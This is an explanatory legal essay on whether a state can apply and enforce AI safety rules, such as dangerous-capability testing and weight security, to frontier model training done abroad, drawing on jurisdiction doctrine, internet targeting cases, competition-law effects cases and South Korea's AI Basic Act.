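# Can a state enforce AI safety rules when training happens outside its borders?

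## What gives a state authority over something done abroad?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company produces one through a training run, a computing process that starts with a first pass over bulk data and continues through later tuning. Training usually takes place in a very large data centre, but little about the finished model ties it to that place. A company with its headquarters in one country can train a model in a second country and sell it to people in a third. If the third country's government fears that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, it may care a good deal about how the model was trained, even though the training happened abroad.

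Three states have an interest in the same training run. The home state is where the developer is headquartered or incorporated. The host state is where the data centre stands. The regulating state wants its safety rules obeyed even though the training happens elsewhere. Whether it has any right to that, and whether the right has any practical effect, depends on jurisdiction, which is a state's authority over people, things and events.

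### Making rules, trying cases, compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds, according to what the state is doing. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, as when a parliament passes a statute on AI training. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts, as when a court hears a complaint against a developer under that statute. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use power to compel compliance, as when an official searches the developer's data centre or freezes its bank account.

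The limits on a state's authority differ depending on whether it is making a law, trying someone under it or enforcing it. A statute about foreign conduct intrudes on the foreign state less than a trial does, and much less than a search. A state must also have valid authority to make a law before it can validly try anyone under it or enforce it, according to a 2006 survey by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law.

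Adjudication is the least settled of the three. Some scholars drop the category and treat the work of courts as either rule-making or enforcement. The Restatement (Fourth) keeps the category but says that customary international law (unwritten law based on what states generally do and accept as binding) hardly limits adjudication, apart from rules such as the immunity of foreign states. Ryngaert thinks this goes too far, since a court that takes on a dispute with only a weak local connection can intrude on another state's affairs just as a legislature can. In practice, a developer sued abroad may get more protection from the court's own domestic law. American courts, for instance, can hear every claim against a foreign company, including claims unrelated to the United States, only if the company's ties to the country make it "essentially at home" there.

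### The Lotus

*The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, is the easiest way to see why enforcement stops at the border, and most discussions of the subject still begin with it. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish steamer, the Boz-Kourt. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and the captain of the Turkish ship for involuntary manslaughter. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the court in The Hague.

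France argued that Turkey needed a basis for jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court sided with Turkey. It held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to people and acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. The judges found no such prohibition, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the law treats much like Turkish soil, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed where its effects occurred.

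The same judgment sets a far stricter rule for exercising power abroad. Unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The judges gave the example of a warship that is nearby when a foreign vessel strikes a ship of the warship's own country. If the captain sends an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence, that breaches international law, even though the warship's state may be entitled to try the case later at home.

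Turkey could try Demons because he had come to Turkey. The article of the Turkish penal code that France said the prosecution relied on applied to foreigners only if police arrested them in Turkey. If the Lotus had gone back to France instead, Turkey would have had the same law but could not have arrested him.

Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024), a group of European and Chinese international lawyers, find in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* that the ban on enforcement abroad still holds, but the broad freedom to legislate does not. States that extend their rules beyond their borders now offer a legal basis for doing so, and other states object when the claim looks excessive. They infer from this practice that a state needs a permissive ground in treaty or custom, normally a "linking point" between the state and what it wants to regulate. The Restatement (Fourth) has a similar requirement,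 a "genuine connection". Ryngaert regrets that it leaves open how much connection is enough, for example whether it suffices that a foreign payment in dollars clears through an American bank. A training run will have many links that are about as weak.

A state may enforce its law in another state's territory if that state consents, either case by case or in advance by treaty. The parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for example, have agreed that each may obtain computer data stored in another's territory if the person with lawful authority over the data agrees to disclose it. An inspector would need similar consent from the host state to examine a training run there.

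Investigators who cannot search a foreign server can also often order a local company that controls it to hand over the data. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. It requires American companies to produce data covered by a warrant or subpoena, wherever they keep it. Whether such an order counts as enforcement at home or abroad is contested. Van Benthem and colleagues decline to say that the law has changed, and Ryngaert's later article, *Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2023), finds that support for a looser view comes disproportionately from the West.

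### The grounds for making rules

The oldest and least disputed basis for a state's authority is territory, which lets it regulate what happens inside its borders. When conduct crosses a border, both the state where it began and the state where it was completed can claim authority on this basis. The second state can do so if just one constituent element of the regulated conduct occurred there. A state that hosts a training run plainly has territorial authority over it. But the location of computing is a poor basis for regulation, since the developer chooses it and can split one job among servers in several countries. Van Benthem and colleagues see this as a reason why data protection law in the EU, and arguably in China, depends more on where the results of processing appear.

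Google Books shows how much a company can gain by choosing where it acts. As Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recount in *AI regulation*, Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and successfully defended the scanning there. European readers could use the service, but Google escaped European liability for the copying because copyright is territorial and the copying had not taken place in Europe. The same problem arises when a company trains an AI model abroad.

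A state can regulate what its nationals, including companies, do abroad on the basis of their nationality. This is the natural basis for a developer's home state to use, and few dispute it. Some states extend it to foreign subsidiaries that their nationals control, which is more controversial. Nationality rarely helps a state regulate a foreign developer, although the state could make rules for its own citizens on the developer's staff.

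Under the effects doctrine, a state can regulate a foreigner's conduct abroad when that conduct has a substantial effect inside the state, even if no part of it took place there. States accept the doctrine most readily in competition law and argue about it elsewhere. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clause based on this doctrine for a planned British law on frontier AI. The clause would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

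Protection of vital interests, or the protective principle, covers conduct abroad that threatens a state's fundamental interests, especially national security. States once used it for a short list of offences such as counterfeiting their currency, and some have since extended it to terrorism and cyberattacks. China's Data Security Law goes further, imposing liability on anyone whose data processing abroad harms China's national security or public interest. The principle is attractive for a government worried about dangerous AI because it may allow the government to act on a threat before any damage occurs. Its weakness is that it could cover almost anything if each state decides for itself which of its interests are vital.

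(Two further grounds matter less here. Some states claim authority over crimes abroad against their nationals, mostly in terrorism cases, and every state may prosecute a few crimes such as genocide.)

Several states can have good grounds for authority over the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them. The 1987 Restatement said that international law required a state to refrain from exercising authority where its claim was unreasonable in light of other states' interests. The current Restatement treats this only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to make the 1987 rule customary law, but he derives a softer duty of restraint from general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention. Either way, a regulating state does not lose its claim merely because the home and host states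 also have claims.

### Where the parts of a training run sit

"Training abroad" suggests one event in one place. It is closer to a bundle of activities, and they need not share a country.

Chips are the most tangible part of AI training. Lawmakers commonly identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used in training, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform that many. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months and a great deal of electricity, and an installation of that size is hard to hide or move.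 The count is a crude measure of danger, because later tuning and letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it also add ability, but regulators can use it to decide where to look.

The training data are more scattered. Caputo says leading models train on about 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Much of that text comes from the internet, so the originals are on servers all over the world. The developer can assemble its copy in one country and train on it in another.

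The staff who design a training run, monitor it and decide when to stop it can work remotely and may never visit the data centre. The finished weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that make up the model, are files that the developer can copy to another country in far less time than it took to produce them. Internal testing for dangerous abilities, done before anyone outside the developer has the model, requires the weights, some chips and skilled testers, which can also be in different places. Many of the decisions that a safety rule is meant to influence will therefore be made at headquarters, in the home state, rather than where the chips are.

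Release, if it happens, is the last step. The developer can sell access to the model while keeping the weights on servers it controls, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. It can instead use the model only inside the company, which is called internal deployment.

### States A, B and C

A single example will serve from here on. A company from state A trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in a data centre in state B. State C has a statute that requires the developer of any such model to test it for dangerous abilities during training and to guard the weights against theft. A and B have no such law. There are three variants:

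1. The company sells access to the model in C through a local subsidiary, with an office, employees and a bank account.
2. The company publishes the weights. People in C download them, but the company has no presence there.
3. The company keeps the model in-house, and nobody in C ever uses it.

Whether C may make the rule depends on the variant. In the first, C has clear territorial authority over the sale and the subsidiary, but it still needs a reason to extend that authority to training in B. A market-access condition, which a firm must meet in order to sell in C, might provide one. In the second, C can regulate the people who run the model on its soil. To regulate the developer, it would have to argue that the company directed its activity at people in C (a targeting test) or that the effects there are substantial. In the third, C can rely only on effects and vital interests, and mostly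 on vital interests if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Whether C can enforce its rules depends on which people and assets it has power over. Lancieri and colleagues point out that large physical assets inside a country expose a company to the state's police powers, while a digital service can be supplied from far away. In the first variant, the subsidiary exposes the company in this way, though perhaps only slightly, because C can fine it, close it, or order it to produce test records. In the second, C can act against people within its borders who host or use the weights, but this doesn't affect the company or undo the training. In the third, C can't enforce its rules unless A or B agrees to help.

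C's authority over the company and its ability to enforce its rules don't always go together. Its claim to protect its national security might be strongest in the third variant, if the company has built something dangerous, but C has no way to enforce its rules in that case. The subsidiary's bank account gives C leverage over the company but no authority over what the company did in B. If the statute reaches too far, a fine under it is also unlawful, even though the money is in C.

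Nor does a state lose its right to make a rule because it cannot enforce it. The United Nations commission cites a German judgment on Holocaust denial online and the French case against Yahoo!, in which the courts held that a state's inability to enforce did not take away its power to legislate or adjudicate. C may become able to enforce its rule later, when the company opens an office there or one of its directors travels through the country. But few companies will plan around that possibility if C is a small market. In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a working paper on the regulation of business across borders, Krisch argues that the formal equality of states is misleading here because, in practice, a few powerful countries can both set such rules and enforce them. The company could obey one state and ignore another that has the same legal claim over the run in B.

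## Does serving a country's users bring a foreign developer under its law?

If the company from state A seeks customers in state C, C can argue that a firm that directs its business at a country should expect to obey that country's law. Courts and legislatures have built this idea into targeting tests. In the United States, these tests mostly decide whether a court may hear a case against an outsider, and the leading cases usually concern one US state's power over a company from another. In the EU, a targeting test also decides whether data protection law applies to a foreign company. A court that may hear a case does not always apply its own law to it, so the American decisions are only an analogy for C's attempt to apply its law to the company. They are still useful because American judges have spent forty years working out what it means to target a place.

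### Aiming at California

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue in California over a National Enquirer story about her that the defendants had written and edited in Florida. The Florida tabloid had a large circulation in California, where Jones lived and worked. The Court reasoned that the defendants had aimed the story at California and knew that the worst of the damage would fall there. Under the three-part test that lower courts drew from the case, the defendant must have acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state, and known that it would cause harm there. Most internet cases depend on whether the defendant expressly aimed the act at the state.

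A website reaches every state, whether or not its owner is aiming at any of them. In 1997 a federal court in Pennsylvania addressed this problem in a trademark suit by Zippo, the lighter maker, against an internet news service called Zippo Dot Com. About 2 percent of the service's roughly 140,000 subscribers lived in Pennsylvania, according to Mondaq's *Media Law Bulletin November 2005* (2005), and it had agreements with seven internet providers there. The judge put websites on a sliding scale. Owners can be sued in a state if their site does business with its residents, but not if the site is passive and only displays information. For sites in between, the court looks at how interactive and commercial they are. The judge found that Zippo Dot Com was doing business with Pennsylvania residents and wrote, in a passage that Internet Library quotes, that if it had not wanted to be sued there,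 "it could have chosen not to sell its services to Pennsylvania residents".

The scale has become less useful because nearly every site is now interactive. The law firm Thompson Coburn describes courts abandoning such early precedents, particularly in defamation cases. But a federal court in Tennessee still used the scale in 2024 in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, where music publishers sued a frontier developer over the use of their lyrics in training. Anthropic had developed its model Claude in California, trained it on computers in Virginia and ran it from servers in Iowa. Its links to Tennessee were three of its 261 employees, who worked from home there, three business customers, and a website that was as available to Tennesseans as to anyone else. The judge put the website in the middle of the scale, found no evidence that Anthropic had sold anything through it to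 people in Tennessee or had sought them out, and sent the case to California. In 2025 a court in New York reached the opposite result and kept a suit by publishers against Perplexity, an AI search company, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025).

*Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025) changed the law more than either of these. Briskin, a Californian, bought athletic wear on his iPhone without knowing that Shopify, a Canadian company, ran the retailer's checkout. He alleged that Shopify put tracking cookies on his phone and used the data to build consumer profiles, which it sold. Shopify answered that it was not aiming at California, since it offered the same service everywhere and only 8 percent of its merchants were in the state. A trial judge and three appeal judges threw the case out, but the full court of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals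 court for the western states, reversed them. It reasoned that Shopify knew from its location technology that the phone was in California and chose to do business with the phone's owner. The court also overruled its earlier decisions requiring a company to give a state some special attention, because under that rule a company could direct its business at all fifty states and escape this kind of jurisdiction in every one.

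The court still requires "something more" than a site that residents can open, but how much more is unclear. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, says he could not tell his students whether aiming everywhere now differs from aiming nowhere, or how Shopify could stay out of California's courts. The law firm alert *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025) calls the decision an outlier, but thirty US states supported California's jurisdiction, so the court is not alone in wanting to reach such companies. A judge dismissed the suit in January 2026 because Briskin had too little evidence of what Shopify did in 2019, then let an amended version proceed in July, according to MLex's *Shopify must face privacy claims in US suit over data collection* (2026).

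### Yahoo's auctions

A French court had faced the same problem across a national border in 2000. Users of Yahoo's American auction site were selling Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law forbids displaying. LICRA, a French anti-racism league, and a Jewish students' union sued in Paris. Yahoo said it ran the site from the United States for Americans and could not tell which visitors were French. The judge pointed out that Yahoo showed French-language advertisements to people who connected from France, so it evidently could tell. A panel of technical experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of users in France from their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked people to declare their nationality. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French users from the material, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

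Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court agreed in 2001, ruling that enforcement would violate the First Amendment. In 2006 the full Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling without deciding whether an American court could enforce the order. Eight of the eleven judges thought that the French groups could be sued in California, but three of those eight considered the dispute premature. Those three and the three judges who found no jurisdiction formed a majority for dismissal. Yahoo had long since banned most Nazi items from its auctions. It presented the ban as its own policy, so it is unclear whether the French order caused it.

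### Signs of targeting in Europe

EU law lets consumers sue a trader in their own country if the trader "directs" its activities there. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in a joint judgment on two holiday disputes, *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. Mr Pammer had booked a freighter voyage with a German company after finding it on an intermediary's website. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, had reserved a room in an Austrian hotel online.

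The court held that there must be evidence from before the contract that the trader was minded to do business with consumers in the other country. A website that people there can open is not enough, and neither is an email address on it. Naming the country as one the trader serves is clear evidence, and so is paying a search engine to bring customers from there. Weaker signs can be enough in combination: a telephone number with an international code, a ".com" address or a foreign one such as ".de", directions for travelling from abroad, reviews by foreign customers, or a choice of languages or currencies other than the trader's own. Whether customers can complete the purchase online is not decisive, though it matters a great deal on the Zippo scale. Nor does the trader have to direct a minimum amount of activity at the country. The European Parliament had rejected a draft requiring a trader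 to have "purposefully directed his activity in a substantial way", which is almost word for word what the Ninth Circuit had looked for in 1997.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, targeting determines both whether the law applies and where someone can sue. Article 3(2) covers a company with no establishment in the EU that processes personal data of people who are there, if the processing is "related to" either offering them goods or services, paid or free, or monitoring their behaviour inside the EU.

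The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit, explains the offering limb with examples in its *Guidelines 3/2018 territorial scope* (2019). An American start-up with no European office is covered if it offers tourists a map app for cities that include Paris and Rome. An Australian news service that sells only to people in Australia is not covered when a subscriber keeps reading it on holiday in Germany, because the company never meant to serve people in Europe.

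The monitoring limb needs no such intention. But according to Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Extraterritorial Application of the GDPR*, which summarises the draft guidelines, collecting personal data online counts as monitoring only if the company has a specific purpose in collecting and reusing data about how people behave. European regulators have relied on this limb against Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company. Gathering web text to train a language model fits it less well, because the developer usually wants examples of language and has no interest in how particular people behave, though it may well collect some of that information too.

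### How far an order can reach

Even when a company is within a court's jurisdiction, judges disagree about whether an order should apply outside the country. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, required Google to remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine worldwide, and fined it 100,000 euros when it refused. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not require this. Google had to remove the results from its versions for all EU countries and seriously discourage people in the EU from getting round the removal. The court noted that many countries outside the EU do not recognise such a right, or balance it differently against the public's access to information. But it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases.

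The Supreme Court of Canada had upheld a worldwide removal order two years earlier, in *Google v. Equustek*. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of selling Equustek's designs as its own. The distributor left the province and kept selling from an unknown location, ignoring court orders. Google removed 345 of the distributor's pages from its Canadian search results, but the distributor moved its goods to new pages, and most of its sales were abroad. Seven of the nine judges thought that only a worldwide removal would work. They added that Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law. Google then got a Californian court to block enforcement of the order in the United States, but the court in British Columbia declined to change it because American law did not forbid Google to comply.

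These cases matter for what C could order a developer to do. Like Yahoo, a company that sells access can cut off users in one country and continue to operate elsewhere. An order to retrain the model is harder to confine to C, because the company must either build a separate version for C or change the one that everybody uses. *Equustek* only weakly supports a retraining order, because the Canadian judges stressed that Google could remove the pages easily, whereas repeating a large training run could take months and be very expensive.

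### Applying the tests to state C

The company that sells access in C through a subsidiary satisfies every one of these tests, and would probably do so without the subsidiary. It has put staff and a bank account in C to win customers there, and it knows that any harm the model does to them will be felt in C. It will name C among the countries it serves and probably quote prices in C's currency. In *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit recalls a suit against a Hong Kong video site that had made its pages load faster in the United States and written its terms with American users in mind. The court in that suit found this sufficient. A developer that rents servers close to C so that its chatbot will answer quickly there does much the same. A developer that does not want to obey C's law can turn away customers from C.

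A company that publishes its model's weights is a harder case. The nearest precedent involves DeCSS, a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, which Pavlovich had posted on an open website. A California appeals court held that he could be sued in California because he knew the program would hurt the film industry there, and because someone who posts on the internet is in effect present everywhere it reaches. In *Pavlovich* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three, holding that knowing the harm would occur in California did not amount to targeting the state.

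Posting weights on a download page looks much like posting DeCSS. People in C can download them, and the developer may never know who did, especially if another company hosts the files. Offering the weights for free does not protect the developer under a rule like the GDPR's, which covers free services. The developer's case would be weaker if it had published instructions in C's language, advertised the model's scores on C's school examinations or held a launch event in C's capital. A licence that excludes residents of C would help the developer, at least if the developer meant it. C's lawyers would cite *Briskin*, but in that case Shopify had put software on a phone that it knew was in California and kept tracking it, whereas a developer that publishes weights need have no contact with the computers that later run them. C might win, but a careful developer could make that unlikely.

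The company that keeps its model in-house offers nothing to anyone in C, so it shows no signs of targeting people there. A rule like the GDPR's could apply if the company used the model to profile people in C from their online activity. But it would govern the profiling, which has little to do with testing the model for dangerous abilities or securing its weights.

### Authority over the training run

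Suppose the company selling access finished its training run in B in March, without the tests that C's statute requires, and starts selling in C in October. C can clearly regulate what the company sells there, but it is much less clear whether entering C's market lets C penalise the company for not running the tests in B.

American product liability law offers C some support. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021), which *Briskin* follows, people injured in Montana and Minnesota sued Ford over allegedly defective cars. Ford objected that it had designed, built and first sold those cars elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the claims only had to "arise out of or relate to" Ford's business in the two states, and that "relate to" did not require a causal link. A Montana court could therefore judge engineering decisions that Ford had made far away and years earlier. C can argue that a model's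 dangerous abilities are like a car's defects because the developer creates them during training, before the model reaches customers.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR has similar wording. The processing must be "related to" the offer, which could include processing that comes before it, and a chatbot company could offer nothing without its training data. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm advising companies that collect data for AI training, warns that the GDPR can apply to such companies outside the EU, depending on the services they provide. According to the EDPB, the whole regulation applies to any processing within its scope. There is also a practical argument that a developer that planned from the start to sell in C should not be able to avoid C's rules about training by finishing the training before it opens for business.

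The developer can fairly respond that the plaintiffs in *Ford* had been hurt by the product in their own states, while C's statute requires tests whether or not anyone is hurt. The company therefore broke the statute in March, before anyone in C had used the model. The developer can also point out that the Court in *Ford* decided only which court could hear the claims, not which state's law governed Ford's engineers.

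The GDPR also helps C less than it first appears to. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Adopts Final Version of Guidelines on Territorial Scope of the GDPR* notes that the regulation applies activity by activity, so running a chatbot for Europeans does not bring everything else the company does under it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, lists extracting, cleaning and storing scraped data as separate processing operations. Under the EDPB's earlier guidelines, people must be in the EU at the moment of the offer or the monitoring, and the developer may not have been offering anything to anyone when it collected its data. This timing also matters for fairness. Rules based on targeting are fair to foreign companies because a company can foresee its obligations and stay away. In March the company may not have decided whether to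 sell in C, and in October it can't go back and run the tests.

The strength of C's claim depends largely on what the duty is for. Testing for dangerous abilities concerns the product that people in C will use, so C has a good claim to demand the results, including results from during training, and to treat the sale of an untested model as the offence. The company then commits the offence in C in October, so C does not need authority over B. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for such models similarly arise when the models reach the market.

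The October sale, however, is a poor reason for C to regulate how the company guards its weights against theft in B in March. If someone steals them from the data centre that month, the danger to C comes from the thief, and it would be just as great if the company had never sold anything in C. C needs to base the duty to guard the weights on the harm it fears from their theft.

The gap between March and October also matters less for an established developer than for a newcomer. A company that already has customers in C when it starts its next training run can hardly say it has not yet decided to serve the country. If it trains the new model on those customers' conversations, it is using data from its service in C, which makes the training much easier to describe as "related to" that service. A newcomer with no customers in C has neither problem, even if its model is just as dangerous.

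## Is harm felt at home enough?

The obvious legal basis for a duty to guard the weights is the effects doctrine, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad that does enough harm at home. Competition law has shaped the doctrine most, because companies can fix prices in one country and charge them to customers in another.

### American antitrust law

The American version goes back to *United States v. Alcoa* (1945). Part of the case concerned a cartel in which a Canadian company and several European producers had set quotas for making aluminium. From 1936 the quotas included metal they shipped to the United States, which discouraged them from selling there. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a state can hold foreigners liable for conduct abroad if it disapproves of the consequences at home. He required both that the companies had intended to affect American imports and that the agreement had actually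 affected them. Once the government had shown intent, the Canadian company had to prove that there was no effect. Hand noted that almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and he did not think Congress had meant to punish every such cut.

In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), American states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, who insure other insurers, of conspiring to stop American companies from offering certain kinds of liability cover. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court held that American antitrust law covers what companies do abroad if they intended and caused a substantial effect in the United States. The justices split over comity, the respect that one country's courts and officials show for another country's laws and interests. Five saw no conflict between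 British and American law, since British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law prohibited. Justice Scalia, for the other four, would have given weight to Britain's interest in regulating the London market.

The Court was more cautious in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel. By then Congress had required the effect on American commerce to be "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable", and to give rise to the claim. The cartel had raised prices in the United States, but these plaintiffs had bought their vitamins in countries such as Ukraine and Ecuador. The Court assumed that their losses were independent of the American ones and held that American law did not cover them. It thought a country could reasonably remedy the domestic harm caused by foreign conduct, but that extending the remedy to harm suffered elsewhere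 was much less reasonable.

### From wood pulp to microchips

The EU's highest court took longer to accept the doctrine. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from Finland, Sweden, North America and elsewhere had coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice upheld the EU's authority without relying on effects. It said that authority depended on where the producers implemented the agreement, and they had done so in Europe by selling there at the coordinated prices.

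In *Gencor* (1999) a lower EU court went further. Two companies wanted to merge their platinum businesses in South Africa, and the South African competition authority had no objection. The European Commission blocked the merger because it would have left two groups dominating the world market. The court upheld the decision, although the mines were in South Africa and the merger had not yet happened. The court found it sufficient that the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe.

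The Court of Justice adopted this "qualified effects" test only in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). It had previously declined to recognise it, according to *The Intel judgment and the extraterritorial application of EU competition* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel 1.06 billion euros for rebates and payments meant to shut out its rival AMD. Some of the rebates went to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. Intel objected that it had made and sold the processors involved outside Europe, for computers that Lenovo would build in China, as Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's judgment in Intel* (2017) explains.

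Under the test, EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if an "immediate and substantial effect" in the EU is foreseeable. The court found each element in the Lenovo deals:

- **Foreseeable.** Probable effects on competition were enough.
- **Immediate.** The deals belonged to a strategy to keep every Lenovo notebook with an AMD processor off the market, including in Europe, so they were capable of an immediate effect there.
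- **Substantial.** Intel called the number of computers negligible. The court looked at the whole strategy against AMD, because examining each deal separately could let a single campaign escape EU law in pieces.

Lenovo had also postponed the worldwide launch of some models that it had planned to sell in a region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The court accepted this as showing "at least potential effects" in Europe.

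Intel won its appeal on a different point, and the General Court later annulled the fine, but the ruling on jurisdiction stands. The Court of Justice gave few reasons for that ruling. *CJEU mandates effects based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the judges departed from their Advocate General on the Lenovo deals and says that one would have expected more guidance from them. The court also rejected Intel's challenge to jurisdiction without discussing its warnings of conflict with other countries' competition authorities and of double punishment.

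### When a statute is silent

Even when the effects doctrine allows a state to regulate conduct abroad, its legislature must choose to do so, and American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York over alleged fraud at its mortgage subsidiary in Florida. For about forty years, lower courts had allowed such suits if enough of the deceptive conduct or its effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach because the securities law gave no clear sign of applying abroad and was concerned with where people bought and sold shares. The decision left Congress free to extend the law abroad, and within a month Congress passed a conduct-and-effects test for securities cases brought by the government.

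If C's courts follow a similar presumption, C must state in its statute that the duties apply to training abroad. Without that statement, the courts could still apply the statute to a sale in C, because that would not be an extraterritorial use of the law. But this would not help C against a company that only trains in B.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to a paraphrase in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025), Article 4 applies the law to acts abroad if they affect the domestic market or users in South Korea. The clause closely follows one in Korea's competition statute. Neither clause qualifies the word "affect", but in a 2014 case about airlines fixing cargo charges, the Korean Supreme Court read the competition clause as requiring a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable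 effect. A foreign developer would presumably ask for the same reading of Article 4.

The Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks from the most advanced systems. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, says these duties apply when training takes more than 10^26 operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology and it could broadly affect fundamental rights. A system must meet all three criteria, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, says the required measures can span the system's life cycle and the company must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duties could therefore cover decisions a developer makes during a training run in another country.

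To give the ministry someone to deal with, the Act requires larger foreign AI companies without an address or place of business in Korea to name a domestic representative. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
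- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures and deals with the ministry over "high-impact" uses of AI, such as medical care or hiring. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that if the representative breaks the law while carrying out these duties, the company is liable as if it had broken the law itself. The fine for failing to name a representative is a flat 20 million won, about $13,000, no matter how many times the company commits the offense.

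Other fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026), the ministry can fine a company for breaching the high-impact rules only after the company has ignored a formal order to correct the breach. The duties already apply, but the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally neither investigate nor fine anyone unless there is serious harm, such as loss of life.

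Foreign developers have been slow to register their representatives in Korea. By August 2026 only Anthropic had both named a representative and completed its registration, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished registering. People in the industry suggested that the companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the ministry, and that some were waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules. The ministry planned to meet them before the end of the year. So far Korea has used its reach abroad to collect contact details, and has not used it to correct how a model is trained.

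The wording may also leave out the most worrying cases. Article 4 refers to the domestic market and users, while the Act has a separate term for people whom AI seriously affects even if they do not use it. A Korean who falls ill in an epidemic that someone started with a model's help may not be a user. The safety duties fall on AI businesses. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) explains that a developer is an AI business if it develops AI and provides it, so a company that keeps its model in-house may not count. Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026) reports that one proposed amendment would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The amendment's sponsors say that the present law has no adequate safety regime for such models.

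### Is a risk an effect?

Training a model in B can harm people in C only if the company releases the model, someone steals it, or it acts outside the lab, for example by breaking into other computers. C wants its rule to apply before any of this happens, when there is only a risk of harm.

*Gencor* is C's best precedent. The Commission acted on a forecast, and the court agreed that it did not have to wait for the merged company to raise the price of platinum. The merger would have changed the structure of the market so that abuse became possible and profitable. C can argue that a model able to help design a pathogen changes its situation in much the same way. *Intel* also supports C, because it refers to probable and potential effects. Waiting makes less sense for AI than for platinum, because nobody can undo a pandemic, whereas a competition authority can fine a cartel and compensate its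 customers afterwards.

These cases give C only partial support, because the EU test treats the likelihood of an effect and its size as separate requirements. Suppose a training run carries a one in a thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people in C. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, which any government would call substantial. But the attack is very unlikely, so it is hard to call it "probable". A cartel, by contrast, usually does raise prices. Neither *Gencor* nor *Intel* establishes that an enormous harm can make up for a small probability.

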